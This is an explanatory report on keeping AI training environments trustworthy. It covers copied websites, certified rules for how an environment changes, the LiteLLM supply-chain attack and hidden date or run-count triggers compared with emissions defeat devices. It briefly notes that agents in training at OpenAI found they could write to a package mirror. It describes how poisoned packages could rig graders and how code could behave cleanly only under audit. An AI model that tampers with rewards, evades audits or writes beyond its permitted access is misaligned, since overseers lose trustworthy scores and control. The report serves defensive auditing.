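XLANG Lab marked the most volatile tasks with a field called "possibility_of_env_change", which does not affect the score. The field shows users which tasks to re-check, and a training team could use it to leave those tasks out or to examine any sudden change in their pass rates.

When a site aggressively blocked automated visitors, XLANG Lab sent the traffic through a proxy or chose a similar site. For example, it moved a ticket task from SeatGeek to Ticketek. Ticketek can redesign its pages too, so the substitution only postpones the problem. Epoch AI found that the lab had changed about another 10% of the task instructions since the July 2025 release. These repairs make progress harder to measure, since a model can score higher just because someone fixed a task it used to fail. XLANG Lab concluded that it should have monitored the tasks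 continuously and built more simulated websites.

### Replacing the websites with copies

The lab followed its own advice in the next version. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The environment comes with 31 websites that the team built and hosts itself, including an email service, a bank and a travel agency. The team did this to avoid changing layouts, blocks on bots and accounts whose history nobody could reproduce. It gave most of the sites invented names, partly so that a model that closes a tab does not go to the real Gmail.

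Each site keeps its data in a structured file. Before an attempt, the set-up script loads the starting file. The model uses the site through a browser, and the grader then reads the final data directly. The grader no longer finds items by their position on a page, so a redesign would not affect it. Each attempt also has its own data, identified by a browser cookie, so one model's bookings do not appear in another's calendar.

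Yuan and colleagues also specify the exact versions of the tasks, website code, OSWorld code and virtual machine images in each official release, and they include hashes of the tasks. They correct mistakes by issuing a new release and leaving the old one unchanged, and they advise comparing results only within the same release. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper from outside the project, reports results on the June 2026 release with its supplied machine image and websites, so others can tell which environment it used.

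Even in this release, models can still search the open web during a task. Model judges, which are language models that grade work a simple rule cannot assess, account for 11.5% of the total score. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, while the *LongHorizon-Harness* experiments used qwen3.7-plus, the same model that carried out the tasks. So the two sets of results come from the same environment, but different models graded part of the work.

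Building websites by hand takes time, and other teams have automated it. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) introduced VeriEnv, in which a coding agent receives screenshots of a real site and writes a working imitation with its own database. The agent tests the imitation in a browser and fixes the faults it finds. A language model then writes tasks, each with a short program that looks up the right answer in the database. The team copied 149 sites for about $540 in total. Each copy cost $3.60 and took 83.5 minutes on average.

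The copies were cheap but unreliable. Of 136 sites analyzed, 39 had failed, often because the coding agent had not written a script to start the server. Four graduate students then examined 30 items sampled from the finished environments, with two students rating each item. They judged 90% of the tasks feasible but only 76% of the graders correct. If the grader errors were equally common on good and bad attempts, a and b would both be 0.24 and the difference in average reward would shrink to 0.52.

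The most common cause of the grading errors was that the copy's data changed between attempts. The coding agent had filled many databases with random data, and the environment did not always reset with the same random seed, the number that makes a random generator repeat its output. A reset could therefore produce different apartments or prices while the grader kept the old answer. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the answer programs reliably reveals these errors. A developer could also prevent them by saving the filled database and restoring it at every reset.

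In *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 94 imitation web applications for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues consider real websites unsuitable because logins, request limits and data that can't be reset prevent a training program from controlling the starting state. Their applications accept any starting state as input, so the same imitation mail program can begin one task with an empty inbox and another with a large backlog without any change to its code.

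The set also includes 16 desktop programs, and it has 32,112 tasks in total. Training on a sample of these tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, and a 397-billion-parameter one from 62.2% to 72.6%. The imitations leave out real login procedures, slow connections, request limits and rare server failures, so a model trained only on imitations gets no practice handling them.

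An environment can also use a recording of a real website instead of an imitation. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) saves every response a site sends during a browsing session and replays the responses later with the network switched off. A browser rarely sends exactly the same request twice, because requests often contain the time or a temporary session code. The software therefore compares two visits, finds the parts of the requests that vary, and ignores them when it looks up the saved response.

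Kar and colleagues kept only recordings where a model had completed the task offline, about 15,600 in total. That filter removes broken recordings, but it also favours stable sites and tasks that the model could already do. A recording contains only what the site returned at the time, so it works poorly for tasks that change something, such as an order or an account. The team generated artificial sites for those tasks.

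### The case for training on the live web

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) argues that real websites are so varied and change so much that a small or artificial set of tasks cannot prepare a model for them. Its training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 live websites, though the 20 most common sites supply about half of the tasks. Still, no team has built copies of websites by hand on anything like this scale.

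After training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small model that reads screenshots, completed 42.9% of 1,167 tasks from websites that did not appear in training, up from 26.2% before. Agents based on the much larger GPT-4o and GPT-5-Thinking, without this training, completed 27.1% and 29.8%.

WebGym's graders also stay valid longer than a stored answer would. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each task, listing the facts a successful attempt must establish. One task asks for an upcoming concert by a prize-winning pianist, and its rubric includes the date, city and venue. Those criteria still apply when the concert schedule changes, although the task becomes impossible if no such concert is planned.

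Training on live websites has the same drawbacks that OSWorld's maintainers met. Kar and colleagues say that it is unstable because pages time out and websites block robots, and they cite WebGym as an example. They are promoting an alternative, but XLANG Lab's list of failures supports their claim. Chae and colleagues add that a model learning by trial and error on a real site can interfere with other people's use of it. An auditor also cannot inspect 127,645 websites, let alone reinspect them every week.

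Training on copies of websites does improve performance on real ones. Kar and colleagues started with the same 8-billion-parameter model as Bai and colleagues and trained it entirely offline. Its success rate rose from 28.6% to 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, a test that uses live websites. Training on Chae and colleagues' copies raised the success rates of two smaller models from 13.2% to 20.5% and from 11.4% to 24.6% on a version of the same test, even with faulty graders. WebGym's gain of 16.7 points is larger than Weblica's 10.6, but the two teams used different tests and training methods, so the figures do not show that training on live sites is more effective.

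The argument for live sites is that they differ from one another and that each one changes over time. Copies can also provide variety if there are enough of them, and Weblica's 15,600 recordings suggest that this is practical. A developer can therefore give up the live web for most tasks without losing much variety. But a model trained on a frozen copy will not see a price or an appointment change halfway through a task unless the designers build the change in.

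### Certifying a rule for change

OSWorld 2.0 includes ten tasks of this sort, in which a new email or chat message may alter the requirements while the model is working. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, set out how to audit such environments. An ordinary audit covers a single starting state, whereas theirs also covers the rule by which the state changes. They write the rule as

ρ = (δ, τ, c, g)

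Here δ is the change to the data, τ is the event that triggers it, c determines what the model is shown about it, and g ensures that the change happens only once. Hostile code can also wait for a trigger, but in EnvOS the designers declare and test the trigger.

One of their tasks is to approve an insurance claim. The correct amount is

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

Suppose a patient claims $900, the deductible is $100 and the policy limit is $1,000, so the right answer is $800. The model opens the policy page, which shows the $1,000 limit. When it goes to the approval form, the program lowers the limit to $600, and the right answer becomes $600. The grader calculates the amount from the limit in the database at the moment of approval, so its answer changes with the data. In the TripAdvisor task, by contrast, the page could change while the grader's expected answer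 stayed the same.

Before any model attempts the task, EnvOS runs five kinds of check:

- The change happens once, after the model has received the old value, and affects no other records.
- The pages show the model what the designers intended it to see, and they agree with the database.
- A scripted user who follows the correct route can still finish the task.
- A scripted user who makes the mistake under study, such as relying on the old limit, fails.
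- The grader accepts valid records and rejects deliberately damaged ones.

If a check cannot run, the environment does not pass. Kadu and colleagues repeat the scripted runs on every generated version of a task, because a sound template can still produce a useless case. For example, with a $500 claim and the same deductible, the right answer is $400 under either limit, so a careless user would pass.

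The certificate then covers the starting data, the rule and the grader. In the formula from the first section, C and the model's own actions now determine the changing limit, rather than anything outside the environment. The environment can change during every rollout and still be the one the auditors approved. The method does not work for a live website, because its owner follows no rule that an auditor could test.

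The experiments show that such changes can make models fail. In a clinic-booking task where an appointment's location changed, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 cases when the site gave no notice, 2 of 16 when the site displayed a reminder to check, and 15 of 16 when the site displayed the new location. In the insurance task, it looked up the policy again without being prompted and got all ten cases right. Kadu and colleagues tested models but did not train them, so it is still unknown whether training in these environments would make models more careful.

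They also tested their own checks on 39 corrupted records of attempts, written by an outside AI agent. The system caught 25 but accepted 12 as clean. It also rejected 3 of 16 valid records. The team disputes 19 of the agent's expected verdicts, so the true error rates are uncertain. Their checks and audits had earlier found 11 defects in their own software, 7 of which had already affected the code behind a recorded model score.

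A certified rule also depends on the software that carries it out, so Kadu and colleagues hash 29 paths in their code repository, along with the relevant container images (packaged copies of the programs and everything they need to run). If any of these differ from the certified version when a run is about to start, EnvOS blocks the run.

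## A poisoned package update: LiteLLM, March 2026

An environment that keeps copies of every website it needs can still download third-party software. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that sends requests to many companies' language models through one interface. A grader might use LiteLLM to call a model judge. The security company SOCRadar notes that it also comes with larger frameworks such as DSPy and OpenHands, so people can install it without knowing.

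The malicious code stole credentials. Nobody has reported that it altered a task, a grader or a reward. But it reached machines whose owners had changed nothing, and code written to corrupt a grader could arrive the same way.

### A security scanner as the way in

The attacker, a group known as TeamPCP, started with Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the group used the credentials Aqua had missed to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a safety check and installed the malicious version automatically, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026).

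LiteLLM believes this is how the group obtained the credentials to publish its packages. But Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the company's researchers could not confirm which machine or session leaked the credentials and do not rule out another route.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attacker used those credentials to upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. Both uploads bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process. Neither version existed in the project's public source code on GitHub, so an auditor who read that code would have found nothing wrong.

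FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* describes the different ways the two versions started their malicious code. In 1.82.7, the code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the component that forwards requests to models. Version 1.82.8 added a ".pth" file. Python reads such files every time it starts and can run instructions in them, so the code ran in every Python program on the machine, including those that didn't use LiteLLM. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

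FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, found it by accident. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, a code editor on an engineer's laptop started one of the company's tools, which depends on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched version 1.82.8. The malicious code launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, and this repeated until the laptop froze. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that the theft would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this bug.

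### How long, and how many

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeat that figure. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, ending when PyPI quarantined the package at 11:25. However, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours.

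PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine, but it is hard to reconcile with the shorter figures. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58 at the earliest. That is about half an hour after the quarantine time that FutureSearch gives. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems.

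The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the longer period. PyPI compared its count with LiteLLM's usual rate of roughly 1,700 installations a minute and concluded that 40–50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. Both counts are of downloads rather than victims, since one automated build system can download the same package hundreds of times a day.

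The most widely repeated figures, 2,500 organisations and 434,000 files, come from CloudSEK, a security company that obtained files the attackers had captured. The second figure is widely misreported as a count of software pipelines. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) warns that the totals "are not a victim count". StepSecurity counted 2,186 organisations and 78,330 distinct secrets in the same data.

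SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations were already in the data before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared, because the attackers had been collecting secrets through Trivy since 19 March. Around 125 organisations first appeared afterwards, but that is not a count of LiteLLM's victims, because some of the earlier ones may also have installed the malicious versions.

Mercor, which supplies training data and tasks to major AI labs, confirmed at the end of March that it was among the companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. Wired reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. The immediate concern was that outsiders might have seen confidential data about how labs train their models. Stolen credentials could also let a thief publish a changed environment under a supplier's name, although nobody has reported this at Mercor. The FBI warned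 in July that criminals would probably use credentials from the campaign long after the original theft, according to The Hacker News.

### What the same access could do to a grader

The ".pth" file in version 1.82.8 would have given an attacker control over any grader written in Python on the same machine. If the grader compares the model's answer with a stored one, code that runs when Python starts could replace that comparison with one that also accepts any answer containing a particular phrase. The grader's file would still have the same hash as on audit day, but the grader would return different scores.

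Version 1.82.7 suggests another method. LiteLLM sends requests to a model judge and returns the verdicts, so malicious code inside it could change a "fail" to a "pass" on the way back, even if the judge and the grader were both working correctly.

To alter a reward usefully, an attacker would need some knowledge of the environment and of what the developer is training, whereas credential theft works on almost any machine. That may be one reason the attackers took keys. The need for this knowledge offers little protection against someone who has already stolen a supplier's files.

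### Why an unchanged environment installs different code

Most environments include a list of the packages they need. The list often gives a range of versions, such as "LiteLLM, version 1.80 or later", and the installer picks the newest one that fits. On 23 March it would have picked 1.82.6, and at 11:00 the next morning it would have picked 1.82.8, which was malicious. After PyPI deleted the malicious versions, it would have picked 1.82.6 again. The list didn't change, so its hash would have matched every time, and auditors testing the environment on the 23rd or the 25th would have seen a clean version.

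If a training run started 100,000 rollouts a day at a steady rate and each installed its packages afresh, about 10,600 would begin during the 2 hours and 32 minutes that PyPI reports. A check at a random moment that day would have had about an 11% chance of falling within that period.

Indirect dependencies make the problem harder to see. An environment may list only DSPy as a dependency, but installing DSPy also installs LiteLLM. FutureSearch found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. Package maintainers had a sensible reason to allow a range of versions. Python normally installs one version of each package, so two libraries that require different exact versions of LiteLLM cannot share an installation.

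Container images raise the same problem when they are built. The recipe for building an image may include a step that installs LiteLLM, and the same recipe can produce a clean image on Monday and a malicious one on Tuesday. An image keeps the package it was built with, so one built during those two and a half hours could have kept running the malicious code for weeks after PyPI removed it. The time a package spends on the index is therefore only the minimum length of the exposure window.

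On GitHub, a tag is a readable name, such as a version number, that points to one commit, but anyone with enough access can point it to another. On 19 March, TeamPCP did this to 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy during automated builds, and to all seven tags of a related tool. Developers who had set their builds to use a specific old version of trivy-action would have received the attacker's code at their next build, without changing their own files.

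Aqua Security says the attack was contained at 20:38 UTC the same evening. But the advisory in Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* lists the trivy-action tags as unsafe until about 05:40 the next morning, some 12 hours after the attack began. According to a summary on daily.dev, the security company GitGuardian checked 30,353 code repositories and found that 474 (1.6%) had run the malicious add-on in that period.

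### Pinning, step by step

Pinning takes several steps, because each one closes a gap that the previous one leaves.

The first step is to pin an exact version, such as LiteLLM 1.82.6, instead of allowing a range. This would have kept the March update out of environments that listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency. It would not have helped an environment that pinned DSPy but let DSPy's requirements determine the LiteLLM version.

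A lockfile solves that problem. A tool creates it by recording the exact version of every package the environment needs, including indirect dependencies. Later installations use those versions instead of selecting them again. A lockfile made before 24 March would have kept the malicious versions out.

The lockfile should also contain a hash of every package, so that the installer rejects any file that differs from the original. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records only names and versions, so its output is not a proper lockfile. Hashes help when an old version number leads to a new file. They would have added no protection against the March update, because the attacker used new version numbers. For tools from GitHub, the equivalent is to request the full commit identifier, which would have protected users from the rewritten Trivy tags.

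Next, the developer builds the container image once and refers to it by its digest, a hash of the image. Every rollout then starts from the same image, even if the recipe would now produce a different one. An image's tag is not enough, because it can later point to a different image. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reported that in a second attack, on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's image tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images for a time. Anyone who requested an earlier image by its digest would still have received that image.

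The developer can also run an internal mirror, a private server that holds approved packages, and block access to the public index. A mirror that contains only reviewed files would have kept the March versions out. Many mirrors instead fetch whatever a user requests and save a copy. Such a mirror would have downloaded version 1.82.8 and kept serving it after PyPI deleted the original. A mirror also needs protection from the models in training, since agents at OpenAI found in 2026 that they could write to one.

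Finally, the environment should install nothing during a rollout. If the image already contains everything the environment needs and the network is closed, a new release cannot get in. The closed network also prevents malicious code already in the image from sending out what it steals, though that code could still change a score.

| Step | Would it have stopped the March update? |
|---|---|
| Exact version of each direct dependency | only if the environment itself asked for LiteLLM |
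| Lockfile that covers indirect dependencies | yes, if made before 24 March |
| Hashes in the lockfile | no further protection, since the version numbers were new |
| Image digest | yes, if the developer built the image before 24 March |
| Internal mirror | yes, if it held only reviewed packages |
| No installation during rollouts | yes for the rollouts, but not for an image built that day |

The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image because its build used pinned dependencies. The build system that ran Trivy, a security scanner, lacked this protection. A training developer should likewise pin the scanners and test tools that auditors use, since these often have access to more secrets than the environment does.

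Installing fewer packages also helps. In May 2026, attackers in another campaign put malicious code into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including Mistral AI's official package. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but was unaffected because it sends the web requests itself instead of installing Mistral's package.

### The objections to pinning

Pinned software misses security fixes. In its March notice, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier. It later disclosed a serious flaw in the part of its proxy that checks users' keys, which affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Anyone who had followed the advice by pinning 1.82.6 avoided the attacker's code but had a flaw that an outsider could exploit.

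The risk is smaller for an environment with no internet connection, because outsiders cannot reach the flaw. But the model in training might reach it. If the model could send requests to the proxy that the grader uses, it could also exploit a weakness in the key check. A developer who pins versions should therefore subscribe to vulnerability notices for them and decide which vulnerabilities matter inside the environment.

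Another objection is that a lockfile, like LAION's picture hashes, records whatever was there at the start. One made at 11:00 on 24 March would have listed version 1.82.8 with a valid hash. After the attack, LiteLLM reviewed 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 container images, searching each for signs of the malicious code and comparing its contents with the matching commit on GitHub. A developer could do the same before certifying a package. The comparison would have exposed both March versions because neither had a matching commit.

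In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) studied npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. They simulated which versions projects would have received at various past dates under different pinning rules. As expected, pinning direct dependencies left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. More surprisingly, it also increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with many dependencies, because of the way npm chooses versions of indirect packages. They conclude that projects need to coordinate their pins, and suggest changes to npm to make this possible.

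This is a strong argument against stopping at the first step in the table. It is a weaker argument against a full lockfile, which fixes the version of every indirect dependency. A library's author cannot easily impose a lockfile on everyone who uses the library, but an environment is a finished application whose developer controls the whole installation.

### Waiting before an update

Developers have to update eventually, but they can avoid very new releases. For example, PyPI recommends a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published within the past three days. With that setting, a request for the newest LiteLLM on 24 March would have installed an older version. The table shows how long the malicious software in these attacks was available. Telnyx is another Python package that the attackers reached through Trivy.

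| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4, 19 March | about 3 hours |
| Rewritten trivy-action tags, 19–20 March | about 12 hours |
| Trivy container images, 22–23 March | about 10 hours |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, 24 March | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx on PyPI, March | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, 21 October | about 1 hour 45 minutes |

A one-day wait would have outlasted all of these periods. It would still have failed against the rewritten trivy-action tags if the rule measured the age of the version number, because those tags had new contents under old version numbers.

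The figures are also biased because they cover only attacks that somebody noticed. People noticed the March attack quickly because it froze a laptop, but a change that made a grader accept a few extra wrong answers would not do that. If everyone waited three days, fewer early users would be able to notice a problem, although security researchers scan new packages without waiting for victims. In the Telnyx case, reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine automatically. But those researchers look for stolen passwords and suspicious connections, and have no reason to test how a package affects somebody's reward.

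Waiting also delays urgent fixes. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. That is reasonable for a public website under attack, but a sealed training environment can usually wait. An attacker who could label a malicious release as a security fix would also bypass the waiting period.

### Auditing what changed

When a developer changes a pinned package version, the old certificate no longer covers the environment. The developer may not need a full new audit, because they can compare the old and new lockfiles and inspect only the differences. One updated package may bring in several others, so the comparison should include indirect dependencies. The reviewer should also compare the files that the installer will use, because someone who read only the project's source code would have missed the March attack.

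The developer should then rerun the grader's original tests, with the same correct answers, wrong answers and scripted cheats, and compare every score. If any score changes, a person needs to find out why before training resumes.

A reviewer can also check who built a release. PyPI now lets projects attach a signed record showing that a package came from their usual build system. This check would have flagged the March packages, which the attacker uploaded directly. LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the attack, and Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* describes plans for isolated builds and short-lived credentials.

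The October attack got past those improvements. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May and never cancelled. On 10 October the attacker used the key to obtain the organisation owner's GitHub access, and then stole two engineers' access. LiteLLM normally required releases to be approved from an account tied to a device in its office, but that week it allowed any two engineers to approve one. The attacker pointed the release system at a different code repository, started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

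LiteLLM's own system therefore built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reported that users downloaded it about 49,000 times and that the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours. The package would have passed a signature check, but it should have failed a comparison with LiteLLM's real source code because it came from somewhere else. Few users make that comparison.

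Inspecting every update takes a lot of work. LiteLLM went from version 1.82 to 1.107 in the seven months between the two attacks, about one minor version every eight days, and an environment may have hundreds of dependencies. Most updates can wait until the end of a training run. If one cannot, the developer should record which rollouts used the old image and which used the new one. After the March attack, LiteLLM's users had to search their build logs for the two bad version numbers. A training team with a record of which image each rollout used could find the affected rollouts and go back to a copy of the model saved before the first of them.

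## Programs that wait for a date, a count or the end of a test

Pinning keeps new code out of an environment, but it also preserves whatever was there at the audit, including any instruction to behave differently later. In the formula from the first section, the harmful code is already in C and takes effect when T, the clock or run counter, reaches a certain value. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a strictly pinned set of coding environments. The builders install dependencies offline from a frozen collection of about 3,000 package files and certify the digest of each finished image rather than the recipe for building it. If one of those files contained code that waited for a date, every later copy of an image that included the file would contain that code too.

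Nobody has publicly reported such a trigger in an environment for training language models. Rathbun and colleagues study a related threat from malicious simulator developers and cloud providers, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies another from attackers who interfere with an agent's training. In both, the trained model responds to the trigger, whereas with a waiting program the environment responds to it and the model learns from the altered scores. The best-documented waiting programs come from ordinary software packages and diesel cars.

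### Tests that fail after a certain day

Harmless date triggers are common. Encrypted connections rely on certificates, which are digital proofs of identity with an expiry date, and encryption software often comes with sample certificates for testing. In *OpenSSL 3.0.3/1.1.1n includes a time-dependent test*, Courtès (2022) reported that two releases of the OpenSSL library had begun to fail one of their own tests because a certificate had expired, although nobody had changed the files. According to wolfSSL's *Expired Test Certificate*, a certificate that expired on 12 May 2025 could cause the same problem in wolfSSL's own tests. A grader that required such a test to pass would fail every correct solution once the certificate expired.

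The right answer can also depend on the date. In a bug report for Day.js, a JavaScript library, the correct output for a time in late April 2020 is "4 months ago". *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) describes a coding agent's successful test, which sets the clock to 22 August 2020 before it checks the output. Without that step, the test would fail today even if the library worked correctly.

Ordinary stability checks miss these faults. *BeyondSWE* (2026) runs the relevant tests five times in each environment and discards tasks with inconsistent results. This catches many random failures, but five runs close together cannot detect a certificate that expires a month later.

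### Nine packages with dates years ahead

In 2023 and 2024, someone using the name shanhai666 published 12 packages on NuGet, the main package index for Microsoft's .NET software. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, reported that nine were malicious and that users had downloaded them 9,488 times.

Most of the nine helper packages work with databases, and they do that job properly. The malicious part is about 20 lines among thousands of lines of working code. After a set date, each database query has a 20% chance of shutting down the program that uses the package. The date is 8 August 2027 in one package and 29 November 2028 in others, so the shutdowns have not started yet.

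Another package, Sharp7Extend, is for programs that control industrial machinery. It causes random crashes from the start until 6 June 2028. It also makes 80% of a program's write commands to the machinery fail without an error message. These failures begin 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts, so a quick test of the commands would find nothing wrong.

Researchers at the security company Socket found the packages and reported them to NuGet on 5 November 2025. Socket's AI scanner had flagged the malicious code in Sharp7Extend. The packages were still available when Pandya's report appeared the next day, but SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* says they have since gone.

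The defences against the LiteLLM attack would not have worked here. A lockfile would have recorded the malicious packages with valid hashes, and a three-day wait would have ended long before anyone reported them. Signed build records only show where a package came from, so they would not have revealed what it would do in 2028.

A training team would soon notice if one query in five crashed, but it might miss a package that used the same delay and then changed scores slightly.

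### A trigger at run 10,000 and an audit of 200

Suppose a grader works correctly for its first 9,999 runs. From run 10,000 onwards, it gives a passing score to a wrong answer in one run in five. Auditors examine 200 runs before admitting the environment.

The auditors see only runs 1 to 200, all of which are clean, so they cannot find the fault however carefully they examine each run. If the bad runs were spread evenly, the chance of 200 runs including none of them would be 0.8^200, which is practically zero.

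| Consecutive runs audited | Runs at or after the trigger | Chance of including a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 9,999 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,003 | 4 | 59% |
| 10,013 | 14 | 96% |

The auditors need 10,013 runs to detect the bad behavior, because only the last 14 come after the trigger. But they don't know where the trigger is, and it could just as well be at run one million. If the trigger is at run 10,000, the counter restarts after the audit and training uses 100,000 rollouts, then about 90,000 rollouts come after the trigger and about 18,000 of those are bad.

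Whether the trigger fires also depends on where the program keeps its count. If 500 machines split the 100,000 rollouts equally and each keeps its own count, every count stops at 200 and the trigger never fires. If the machines keep a single count in one database, the trigger fires after a tenth of the training.

If a program waits for a certain date to change, even a million runs before that date would be clean. The audit's 200 clean runs are therefore evidence only about the conditions it was run under, including the date, the run count and the machine.

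### Cars that recognised the laboratory

A program can also behave well only while it appears to be under inspection. Volkswagen's diesel software did this for years. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

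In the standard laboratory test, where a car drives on rollers, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, below the limit of about 0.043. The third car, a BMW, met the limit on most road routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly ones.

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software in nearly half a million US cars to detect emissions tests. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later worked out how it operated. When the engine started under normal conditions, the software at first treated the journey as a test. It then compared the distance travelled over time with stored profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. Once the journey had departed from every profile, the car could switch to its road settings, which allowed higher emissions. Some later versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel.

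This method does not have to identify every ordinary journey. If the software classifies a trip to the shops as a test, the car merely runs clean for longer. General Motors used a single detail in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the software treated running air conditioning as proof that the car was not in a test. An environment could likewise alter scores only when some detail showed that it was not under audit.

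Contag and colleagues also found a simpler device in the software of a Fiat 500X. After the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the car cleaned its nitrogen-oxide trap less often. They note that this matches the length of standard tests. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, but a timer set to roughly the length of a test works without detecting one.

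US authorities already required manufacturers to test cars in use after approval, and the Environmental Protection Agency tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices*," reports that neither set of tests found the defeat devices and concludes that non-standard testing was needed to reveal them. Repeating an audit is therefore of little use if the program can recognise the repeat.

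### European checks on approved vehicles

After the scandal, the European Union revised its rules to require national checks and to get cars tested in real driving conditions (Council of the EU, *Approval and market surveillance for cars*). Under the consolidated regulation (European Union, 2024), each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five tests. Authorities that carry out more than five tests must devote at least 20% of the required minimum to emissions.

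A country that registered two million new vehicles would have to test 50, including at least ten for emissions. Authorities can also demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms. The European Commission carries out its own tests, and it can't use the same outside testing service that tested the vehicle for approval.

One in 40,000 is a small sample, but all cars of one model may run the same software, so a road test of a single car could expose a fault in all of them, as long as the sample includes the affected model. Testing all of Volkswagen's half-million US cars in the standard laboratory could have found nothing.

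The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found no violations in its standard laboratory and road tests of exhaust emissions in 2023. The French ecology ministry reports that nine vehicles from three Stellantis families passed both kinds of test for 2025. Passing both is stronger evidence of compliance than passing laboratory tests alone, but software could still behave differently in conditions that neither test covered.

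### Reading for clocks, counters and machine names

An auditor can find a trigger before it fires by reading the code. The auditor first lists every place where the environment or one of its dependencies reads the time, keeps a count between runs, or identifies the machine, network or user account. The auditor then follows each value to see whether it can affect the score or anything the model sees.

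Most uses of the clock are harmless, such as recording times in logs, stopping tasks that run too long and calculating future booking dates. Searching only for uses of the clock therefore produces many false alarms, but a reward that depends on the clock needs an explanation.

Software can do part of this work. Contag and colleagues built a tool that searched car software for comparisons with test profiles. It successfully analysed 924 software images, in less than two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, 333 of which had at least one active profile. They estimate that the tool was at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers.

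The tool looked for devices of Volkswagen's type and was not designed to find Fiat's timer. Labels did not help either, because the documentation called Volkswagen's test detector an "acoustic condition". Bosch developed the software, but each carmaker chose the values that determined how it behaved, so the settings mattered as much as the code. Auditors of a training environment should likewise read the configuration that training will use, as well as the program.

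No team can read thousands of package files closely. Many packages also contain compiled code, which is much harder to follow than the original source. Automated scanners can flag what people should read first, and removing unnecessary packages leaves less for both to check.

### Running with the clock moved forward

Auditors can also run the environment with the clock set to a future date. The Linux project openSUSE does this to find accidental faults. A developer wrote on an openSUSE mailing list that he usually tests software 16 years ahead because he expects some people to use it for that long. One database package failed its tests because the server refused dates after 2038.

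Many failures occur in 2038 because some programs store time as a number that becomes too large on 19 January of that year. openSUSE's *Open-Source Community Tackling Y2K38 Epoch* (2026) reports that numerous packages failed to build or pass their tests with the clock set to 2038. Other packages fail sooner. openSUSE's *trackerbug* describes tests that assume their cookies or certificates are still valid, and an openSUSE list of problems includes packages that stop building in 2024 or 2026.

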